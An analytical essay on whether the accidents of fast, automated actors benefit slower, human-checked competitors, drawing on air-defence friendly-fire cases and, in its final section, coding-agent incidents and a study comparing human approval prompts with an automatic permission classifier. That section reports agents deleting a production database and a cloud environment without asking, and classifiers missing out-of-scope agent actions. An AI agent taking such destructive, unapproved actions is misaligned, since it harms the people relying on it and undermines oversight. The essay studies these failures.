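# Do the accidents of faster autonomous rivals help slower, human-checked actors?

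## When a faster rival's accidents would help a slower actor

Companies, armed forces and AI developers increasingly let machines act before anyone has checked what they are about to do, while some of their competitors keep a person in the decision. Suppose two online shops sell the same goods at the same prices. At the automatic shop, software reads a customer's complaint and pays the refund itself. At the clerks' shop, the same software drafts the refund and a clerk reads it before any money leaves. The automatic shop's customers get their money in seconds and the clerks' customers wait until the next day, so over time buyers move to the automatic shop. Then the automatic shop's software goes wrong and pays out a large amount of money that nobody asked for. The question is whether this helps the clerks' shop.

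The automatic shop is a *fast actor*, meaning a firm, armed force or developer whose machines act without a person approving each action. The clerks' shop is a *slower actor*, a competitor that has a person decide whether the machine's output leads to action. The *human check* is that person's approval, or their power to stop the machine before an action takes effect. The *speed edge* is what the fast actor gains by acting sooner or more often, which for the automatic shop is happier customers and a smaller wage bill.

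An *accident* is unintended harm that a system causes by doing something its owner did not want, without an attacker behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes cases in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The distinction matters little to a competitor, because the owner's loss is the same either way. Any loss that falls on others, such as the bank that has to claw back the payments, is the *spillover*. *Systemic risk* is the risk that one failure spreads through connected actors until the whole system fails. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption can set off a disproportionate collapse.

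### The case for waiting, and the case for speed

On the hopeful view, human checks help the slower actor because approval takes time, and in that time somebody can notice that the refund is absurd, or that the aircraft on the screen belongs to an ally. A fast actor gains its edge by removing that time. It then collects many small gains but suffers rare, large losses, perhaps after years in which little goes wrong. It cannot get rid of the losses without giving up the speed, so a patient competitor only has to stay in business until they happen. If this is right, people who want to keep a human in the decision need not fear losing to those who don't.

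Defenders of speed grant that accidents happen, but they think fast actors survive them, learn from them, and leave bystanders with much of the damage. The automatic shop writes off its loss, patches the software by next week and keeps its edge, while the clerks' shop has been losing customers every day in the meantime. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, made the military version of this argument in a memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asked them to accept this as a premise. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he added that the department now treats obstacles such as test and evaluation as operational risks, though testing is one of the places where an accident might be caught early. A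 2024 essay in the US Army War College's War Room also favored speed, arguing on less political grounds that systems which rely on human decisions will perform worse and worse as battle speeds up and the decisions grow more complex.

### Why speed makes a mistake bigger

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund software pay $50 to customers who have returned nothing. The automatic shop makes 40 such payments a minute, and half an hour goes by before an accountant sees the balance falling and pulls the plug. That comes to 1,200 payments and $60,000. The clerks' shop installs the same update. Its clerks approve four refunds a minute between them, and after five minutes one of them wonders why a man who bought nothing is getting $50. By then they have let through 20 payments, or $1,000. In general:

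*loss = wrong actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops them*

The automatic shop has lost sixty times as much from an identical fault, because it paid refunds ten times as fast for six times as long. But its speed also lets it handle ten times the refunds on every good day. If its advantage over a competitor grows in proportion to that volume, speed multiplies its gains and losses alike, and only the sixfold difference in time affects the comparison. The hopeful view therefore depends mostly on how long a fast actor's errors run before anyone stops them. The exception is a single loss larger than the firm's reserves, since a bankrupt firm can't make later gains to offset it (the trading firm Knight Capital came close to this in 2012).

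By the same calculation, a careless human check is worth little. Had the clerks clicked "approve" without reading, the error would have run for the full half hour and cost $6,000. Their shop would have done no better per refund than the automatic one, while also paying their wages. Drawing on more than 35 years' experience as an engineering psychologist with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, John Hawley concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also found that people are very poor at supervising machines, because they have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. An actor with a bored or untrained operator may therefore believe it is a slower, human-checked actor when it is in effect a fast one.

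Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, works through a similar multiplication for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do, once it begins to fail, before a person can correct it. This grows with the hazard of the task, the pace of attacks, the ammunition on board, the area within reach and the delay before correction. That delay depends on the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless someone intervenes. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene until the task is over.

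To isolate the effect, Scharre compared four anti-radar weapons, two real and two hypothetical. He supposed that all four had the same sensor and the same fault, which made them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes at a target that a person has picked, so a wrong object would have to lie in its narrow view at the wrong moment.
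- The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles in search of radars, stays up for more than two and a half hours. It has far more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one.
- A drone that asks a remote controller before each shot might send one missile astray, after which the controller can refuse the rest.
- A drone that does not ask can go on hitting wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

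A flaw is more dangerous in a whole fleet because every copy has it. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same one. A machine can therefore fail less often than a person and still be more dangerous. Even if a weapon had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces) at each encounter, a campaign with millions of encounters would produce hundreds of such attacks. Scharre was reasoning about design and had no accident record to draw on, since autonomous weapons, as he noted, generally did not exist yet.

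He also made clear that a human check stops helping when decisions must be made very quickly. In chess at the time, a person working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might do harm. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, because a salvo of rockets can arrive faster than a crew can authorise shots. An army that insisted on approving each shot would lose its base long before the other side's software had an accident.

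### Accidents that careful people still have

A slower actor would gain nothing by waiting for a faster rival's rare large losses if the rival could engineer them away. The best-known argument that it cannot comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published it in 1984. He recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that the theory grew out of a request for a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will occasionally turn small local failures into a general collapse, however hard people try to prevent it. He called such a collapse a normal accident because it is bound to happen eventually, even if very rarely.

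In Scharre's account of the accident at the plant, a seal leaked and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that sent cooling water to the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hung over the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, while its own indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, and the clean-up cost $1 billion. These operators were awake, trained and free to intervene, and they still needed more than two hours to learn what was wrong. So in a complex system, the number of minutes in the multiplication above can be large for the slower actor too.

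Perrow traced part of the trouble to designs that put efficiency and speed first, and he recommended building in modules so that a failure in one stays there. Scharre thinks a human check works similarly, separating actions as a circuit breaker would so that one error does not become fifty. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow was warier of added safeguards, because each makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident. Checking actions one at a time also misses some faults. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, points out that accidents can occur when no component has failed. A clerk who sees one reasonable refund after another will not see that together they are emptying the account.

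How much comfort a slower actor can take from Perrow's theory of normal accidents depends on whether its rival's accidents fit the theory. Perrow called an accident normal only if everyone had been trying hard to play safe, so he excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on bad management. Scharre lists Fukushima among the accidents that befall careful organisations, but Perrow seems to be right, since the plant's owner had by then admitted that it knew of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chose to ignore them. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, describes another case outside the theory. In the last days of the Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss a missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch.

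Failures like these weaken the case for waiting, because a fast actor can fix them and keep its speed. Some organisations do learn from accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme covering design, materials, fabrication and testing, and by 2003 it had lost one more, a boat the programme had not certified. Scharre, who cites this record, doubts that many armed forces could apply such discipline to all their autonomous weapons. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives a reason to expect slow learning in AI as well. Mature industries took decades to build their safety norms, often after accidents, and an organisation that breaks a norm without disaster gradually comes to see the breach as normal. It is still unclear which kind of accident a particular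 AI system will have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that nobody can apply Perrow's theory to a given AI deployment without an account of the interactions inside it.

### What the slower actor has to find out

Four questions decide whether a slower actor should count on its rival's accidents.

If the faster actor errs more often than the human-checked one, it does more harm for the same amount of work, whether that work is measured in refunds, flights or miles driven. The comparison has to include the mistakes people make on the slower side, and it has to judge the human check as tired people actually perform it. One spectacular machine failure does not show which side errs more, and systems with human operators also fail, as when Patriot batteries with human crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

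*Does the fast actor lose enough from its errors?* It does if the losses it bears itself over several years exceed what its speed earned over the same years. A single loss can also be enough if it ruins the fast actor or makes it bring back the human check. A fine equal to a week's extra profit would not be enough.

For a faster rival's accident to help a slower actor, the customers, contracts or territory the rival loses have to go to a competitor with a human check, or buyers or regulators have to respond by demanding a human check from everyone. Customers who leave an automated shop may simply move to another automated shop, which doesn't help shops with human clerks. If everyone had to have a human check, the slower actor would gain because it already has one, while its rivals would have to start paying for theirs. In a war between two sides, only the slower side can gain from the faster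 side's accident, provided it is strong enough to take advantage.

*Who else does the accident hurt?* Harm beyond the rival weakens the case that its accident helps a slower actor, especially if the slower actor is among the victims. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes for people who traded by hand as well as for the owners of fast algorithms. Scharre fears a military counterpart, a "flash war", in which autonomous systems set each other off and humans lose control of the conflict. Regulators can stop trading on a stock exchange, but no one has that power over two armies. If the slower actor's share of the damage is larger than what it gains from the rival's misfortune, the accident has left it worse off, even if the rival lost far more.

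## Comparing error rates in air defence: automated and human-made friendly fire

For more than forty years, armies have had air-defence weapons that can fire without human approval, and in that time both these weapons and human operators have shot down aircraft by mistake. This makes air defence a good case for studying whether a fast actor errs more often than one with a human check, but a simple count of accidents can easily mislead.

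Suppose that in one war an automatic battery shoots down two friendly aircraft, while a battery whose crew approves every shot shoots down one. The automatic battery looks twice as dangerous. If 40,000 friendly aircraft flew past it, though, and only 10,000 flew past the other, then it hit one in 20,000 and the careful crew hit one in 10,000. An error rate needs a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. It also has to cover both of the mistakes open to an air-defence crew, which can fire at a friend or let an enemy through. A crew that never fires will have a spotless record on friendly fire and may lose the base it is guarding. So the comparison should add the two together:

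*expected harm = (friends in range × chance of hitting each × harm) + (enemies in range × chance of missing each × harm)*

People who call an automated weapon unsafe usually have the friends in mind, while the armies that buy it are thinking of the enemies.

### How a Patriot battery chose its targets

The Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer follows the object as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so directly threatens the battery. The crew in the control van is supposed to add information the radar cannot detect, such as whether friendly jets are due to return along that route.

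In semi-automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, a Patriot battery does not fire until an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and missing a warhead would have been far worse than a false alarm. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in much more crowded air. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode's logic was too "brittle", meaning that it handled ambiguous cases unreliably, and the Army's guidance at first told crews not to use that mode.

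In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for a person to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army concluded that it worked. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" that grew from this apparent success. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training didn't cover this.

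During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classed a British Tornado flying back to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but the rules allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

The crew could do little in those seconds. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that this identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises. The crew also could not easily check with anyone else, because Army batteries, Air Force radar planes and Navy ships did not reliably share what they detected, and some batteries had a weak link even to their own battalion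 headquarters. They had only the computer's label to go on, and they had been trained to believe it. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

Between the two Patriot shootdowns, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board counts this as one of the war's three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. It rarely comes up in arguments about automation, perhaps because a person pulled the trigger, but much as in the other two cases, the cause was that someone had a few pieces of bad information about an object and nobody to ask.

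### The second shootdown, after the rules had changed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a human check by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying tracks, but it could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot.

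Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, wanted his batteries prepared in case they had to shoot, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Only standby had kept the launchers from firing, so the first available one fired as soon as it came up. Its interceptor was a newer type that searches with its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. With no ballistic missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

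A person's order formally stood between the computer's label and the launch, but nobody decided to shoot at that track. The standby rule applied to the launchers, and it is reasonable to bring a launcher to ready before deciding whether to fire. The director meant only to prepare, but because of how the system was set up, his order approved the shot. Commanders had added a step that did not require anyone to judge whether the track was real.

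The missile could still have been aborted in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort it and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging unfairly with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board is right that somebody could have stopped the missile, but the director would have had to realise within seconds that an order he thought of as preparation had started an attack, and then that the target did not exist. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

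### Crews who supervise without practising

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how such accidents could happen, and how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that boredom was only part of the problem. He said the automatic mode had changed the crew's work from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army was still training them to operate it.

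Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating an older one. The machine handles the routine cases and leaves people the ones it cannot handle, so the supervisor needs to know how the computer reaches its labels and when to doubt them. Yet supervisors get less practice than operators of older weapons did, because the machine does the work that operators used to learn from. After 1991 the Army made this worse by cutting training time and putting less experienced people in the crews. Training consisted largely of drills, which made crews quick at routine tasks and therefore confident that they were ready for combat.

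The Army tried to fix this. It rewrote software, added oversight to the chain of command, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team judged that mistaken shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in a mid-2000s test of the new software. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare operators for the upgraded system. Ten years later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

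The 2003 shootdowns hardly qualify as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, though Hawley calls them that, because the people responsible had not been trying hard to play safe. Hawley had set out the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 working paper but made no progress with the Army's developers. Twelve years later, one of the lead specialists on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything. So the accidents were avoidable, and in principle a competitor should expect an avoidable fault to disappear once it has killed someone. This one persisted for well over a decade because the remedy was long, expensive training that conflicted with the way the Army moves people between jobs. A fast actor's fixable faults may last much longer than engineers would expect if fixing them means changing how it trains and assigns people.

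### When people make the decision

Three cases show how people with time to think make the same mistakes, so none of this favours the slower actor.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. Under stress, the crew misread the ship's radar system and took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The Navy's investigators later found that the system had correctly shown it climbing. Hawley lists the case among disasters that specialists in human error had discussed widely, but he found no mention of it in two decades of the Army's human-factors reviews of Patriot.

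The US Navy's more recent error destroyed an aircraft but killed no one. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier it was operating with in the Red Sea. The ship's captain had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. One crew ejected before a missile hit their aircraft. The other crew stayed in their aircraft, and the second missile narrowly missed it. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

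The investigators put part of the blame on the human check on the captain. The Navy's statement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that nobody on board pushed back hard enough. It also says the cruiser and the carrier group had trained together too little. The captain also had poor information. Seck names failed equipment as a contributor, and RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* adds that the investigators found poor tracking, identification failures and a tired crew. Calling this human error and the Tornado shootdown machine error reflects little more than who or what acted last, because in both cases faulty sensors and data links gave people a false picture, which they accepted.

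In the most recent and least settled case, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to mistaken fire from "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack and says Kuwait has acknowledged the incident (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

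Press reports soon pointed to a pilot, not the ground-based missile batteries that "air defenses" suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was the suspect and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a more specific account from The Wall Street Journal's sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes that claim as uncorroborated. He also reports that in June Iranian state television interviewed three masked men who said their bombing raid on a US camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They have an obvious motive to say so, and they dated their raid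 to the second day of the war, while the jets fell on the third, Kuwaiti time.

The command opened an investigation in March and does not appear to have published a result. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire without identifying a shooter or a cause. They are three of the four F-15Es that the United States is known to have lost outright in the war. It is still unconfirmed whether a pilot fired, whether he acted alone, and whether the American jets had their transponders on.

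If the press account is right, the incident reflects badly on human judgement, because a fighter pilot has options that a Patriot crew lacks. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots are supposed to query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, go and look at the aircraft. He inferred from the crews' survival that the shots had come from behind, probably with small heat-seeking missiles. One person with the wrong idea of who was in front of him may have made the same mistake three times in a row, like the faulty drone in Scharre's comparison.

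The day before, the defences had made the opposite error when they failed to stop an Iranian drone, which hit a US command post at a Kuwaiti port and killed six soldiers. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that Army investigators found that allied forces had intercepted most of the Iranian attacks but had not detected this drone. The Wall Street Journal's source said that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when the American jets appeared on their radar. The two errors in the sum are therefore not independent when people make the decisions. If an enemy gets through one day, people are more likely to fire at a friend the next. A computer's threshold for firing stays where its programmers and crew have set it, which is an advantage if they set it well.

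### Which number to divide by

The Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 yield very different error rates depending on whether they are compared with shots fired or with friendly flights. By Hawley's count, US units fired at 11 targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly. The Army Research Laboratory reported the resulting 18% error rate, which alarmed the Army. The Defense Science Board instead noted that Patriot units faced nine missile attacks in 30 days amid 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

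| Two shootdowns divided by | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US Patriot units | 18% | How often a shot went at a friend |
| 41,000 friendly flights | about 1 in 20,500 | How often a flight ended this way, wherever it went |
| Millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | about 1 in a million or lower | How often a chance to make the mistake led to a shootdown |

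All three figures are correct. The 18% is the most quoted but the least useful for a comparison, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq happened to fire. If Iraq had fired 200 and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 1% of engagements, and if it had fired none, they would have been 100%. The sample is also very small. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

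Nobody seems to have published a denominator for the human side. To compare the Vincennes with a Patriot battery, one would need to know how many airliners the crews of US warships in the Gulf had tracked and left alone. For the Gettysburg, one would need the number of friendly jets that approached while her crew was on guard against missiles. The commander of US forces said on 3 March 2026 that American fighters had carried out 2,000 strikes on Iran. That figure is a poor denominator for the three lost F-15Es, because a strike is not a flight and most of those flights may never have come near a Kuwaiti pilot with a reason to shoot. The human cases we know about are the ones that went wrong, because no investigation followed the many times that a captain or a pilot looked twice and held fire.

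There are no good numbers to show whether automated air defence hits friends more or less often than people do. The best argument for the human check is that the Patriot crews had only seconds to decide and were poorly trained. With several minutes and good training, a person might have saved both aircraft. However, the crew of the Vincennes had minutes, in conditions no more confusing than those over Iraq, and still shot down an airliner.

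The tasks also differ, to the slower actor's disadvantage. Even Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, accepts that a crew working at human pace could not intercept a ballistic missile. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, reported that the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and judged the missile defence a "substantial success".

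By the calculation above, this strongly favours the fast actor. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns, while the one missile that got through at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers. If each of the nine missiles of 2003 had just over a 1% chance of killing as many, the expected deaths from not intercepting them would equal the deaths from friendly fire. This estimate is crude, since Dhahran was an exceptionally deadly hit and nobody knows where the nine would have landed. But the Patriots' accidents would have had to be many times worse to justify a commander choosing no missile defence over the automatic mode.

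After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, temporarily withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, so every shot needed the Air Force's specific permission. Hawley thinks there is often too little time to get permission before engaging a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect made Patriot unusable. Two accidents thus made a fast actor give up its speed, as a slower rival would hope, but Iraq did not benefit because it launched no more ballistic missiles.

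A rule that let the machine handle missiles but left decisions about aircraft to people would not have put the Tornado or the F/A-18 case before a person, because the computer classifies the targets. It had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the radar echo that led to the F/A-18 shootdown as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's advice was partly in line with such a rule, since it called for more operator control but accepted that heavy missile attacks need a largely automatic system.

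## Comparing error rates in software: AI agents with and without a person's approval

Coding agents allow a fairer comparison than air defence, because the same agent can do the same job with or without a human check. A *coding agent* is a program built on a language model that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer or a company's servers. Many show an *approval prompt*, which asks the user to allow a command before it runs. Developers who answer these prompts are the slower actors in this comparison, and those who switch them off are the faster ones. The slower developers are safer only if they refuse harmful commands.

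### A deleted database and a 13-hour outage

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to run their businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found login details that did not match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem, without asking a person, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume also held the live database and its backups. In a post the next day, quoted by LatestLY, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the deletion took a single request to Railway and nine seconds.

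The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis in which the rental companies had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the agent had used an access token, a kind of password for programs, with much broader powers than the task required, and Railway later helped recover the data and repaired its safeguards.

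Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so only a check before the command could have saved the database. An approval prompt probably would not have been enough. The person would have seen a request to delete a storage volume during work on a test system, and would have had to know that the same volume held the live data. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary case. A standard command to clean up and rebuild a project deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents the command does not show. The command would look harmless even to an alert person.

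A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and backups kept elsewhere would have limited the damage. Both are cheap, and neither requires a person's approval. PocketOS's accident therefore looks like Dhahran, in that a fast actor can fix the fault without slowing down. A competitor whose developer carefully checked every prompt could not have counted on such an accident happening twice.

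The second accident was smaller, and the parties disagree about its cause. Part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Decoder reported that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Some Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another incident, involving a different Amazon AI tool.

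Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. It calls the claim of a second outage entirely false. In a statement added to The Decoder's article, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it may take.

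The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than the rebuttal's tone suggests. Someone had given a role too much power, and a program with that role deleted an environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, though that doesn't mean a person would have chosen to. Afterwards the company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This added a second person's check only to the dangerous actions, whether a person or a program proposes them.

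Two stories are little evidence of how often such accidents happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* attempts a count, using more than 7,200 public reports of AI security and operational incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It verified 344 cases in which agents had damaged organisations. In 188 of them no outside attacker was involved, which is nearly six such accidents a month. Cyera sells security products, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) explicitly ties the problem to the launch of one called Agent Guardian, so the company gains if customers find the number frightening. The true total could still be higher, because companies have reason to keep quiet about accidents such as a deleted database.

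Either way, the count isn't divided by the number of actions agents took, which was far higher in 2026 than in 2023. The figure of two Patriot shootdowns has the same problem. There is also no matching list of databases that people deleted without an agent. The count does show that agents can do serious harm with no attacker involved, but the PocketOS case had already shown that.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

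A fair comparison would give people and an automatic check the same dangerous commands and count how many each stops. Anthropic ran that experiment in 2026 on its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results in August.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each potentially harmful action. In *auto mode*, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) does this instead, blocking actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about everything. A developer in auto mode is therefore a fast actor, though the classifier still checks the agent's actions.

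Anthropic suspected that people were not really reading Claude Code's permission prompts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, since most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The settings people chose are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Engineers call this problem *approval fatigue*: the more prompts people see, the less attention they give each one.

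For the experiment, an outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it had no consequences. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

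The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and let through only 6 that testers refused. The other two cells of the table below were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

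The right-hand column is relevant to an actor considering both checks. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, people caught 6, about 5%. Adding a person's approval after the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted the person for every action. People added so little because they refused few commands, and the classifier also blocked nearly all of those.

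People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline resembles Hawley's complaint about Patriot crews. Anthropic says a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so the 5% rate is probably closer to the protection a person provides when approving commands all afternoon.

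By the same multiplication as for the online shops, the fast actor can run many more commands at these rates and still let through fewer dangerous ones. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so a developer using auto mode would have to run nearly eight times as many commands as one answering prompts to let through as many dangerous ones. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers deliver about 25% more finished changes. Even if their agents ran twice as many commands to do so, they would let through far fewer dangerous ones.

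### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier and published the comparison. It also sells Claude Code, and a mode that lets the agent work for hours without stopping makes the product more attractive and probably increases its use. These are reasons to treat the result with caution, though the comparison is well designed and the gap is very large.

The testers also had nothing at stake, because none of them was working on his own project. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. A developer with his own customers' data at risk would presumably look harder, but how much harder is unknown. The users who turned off their prompts did so even though they were working on real projects.

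The experiment's score also doesn't count harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's earlier figures for auto mode on real traffic, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the actions in which an agent went further than it should have. The 0.4% rate is tolerable, since a developer whose agent takes 500 harmless actions would see about two of them blocked, compared with 500 questions if the program asked about each one.

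Independent tests have found the automatic check much weaker on harder material. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it missed most of the out-of-scope actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. Wu and colleagues ran it with another company's model as the classifier and found that it reduced harm only modestly. Neither team gave people the same tasks, so the results lower the estimate of how well the check works but are no reason to raise the estimate for a person. A person might do better when the instructions are ambiguous, since the user at least knows what he meant, but nobody seems to have measured this.

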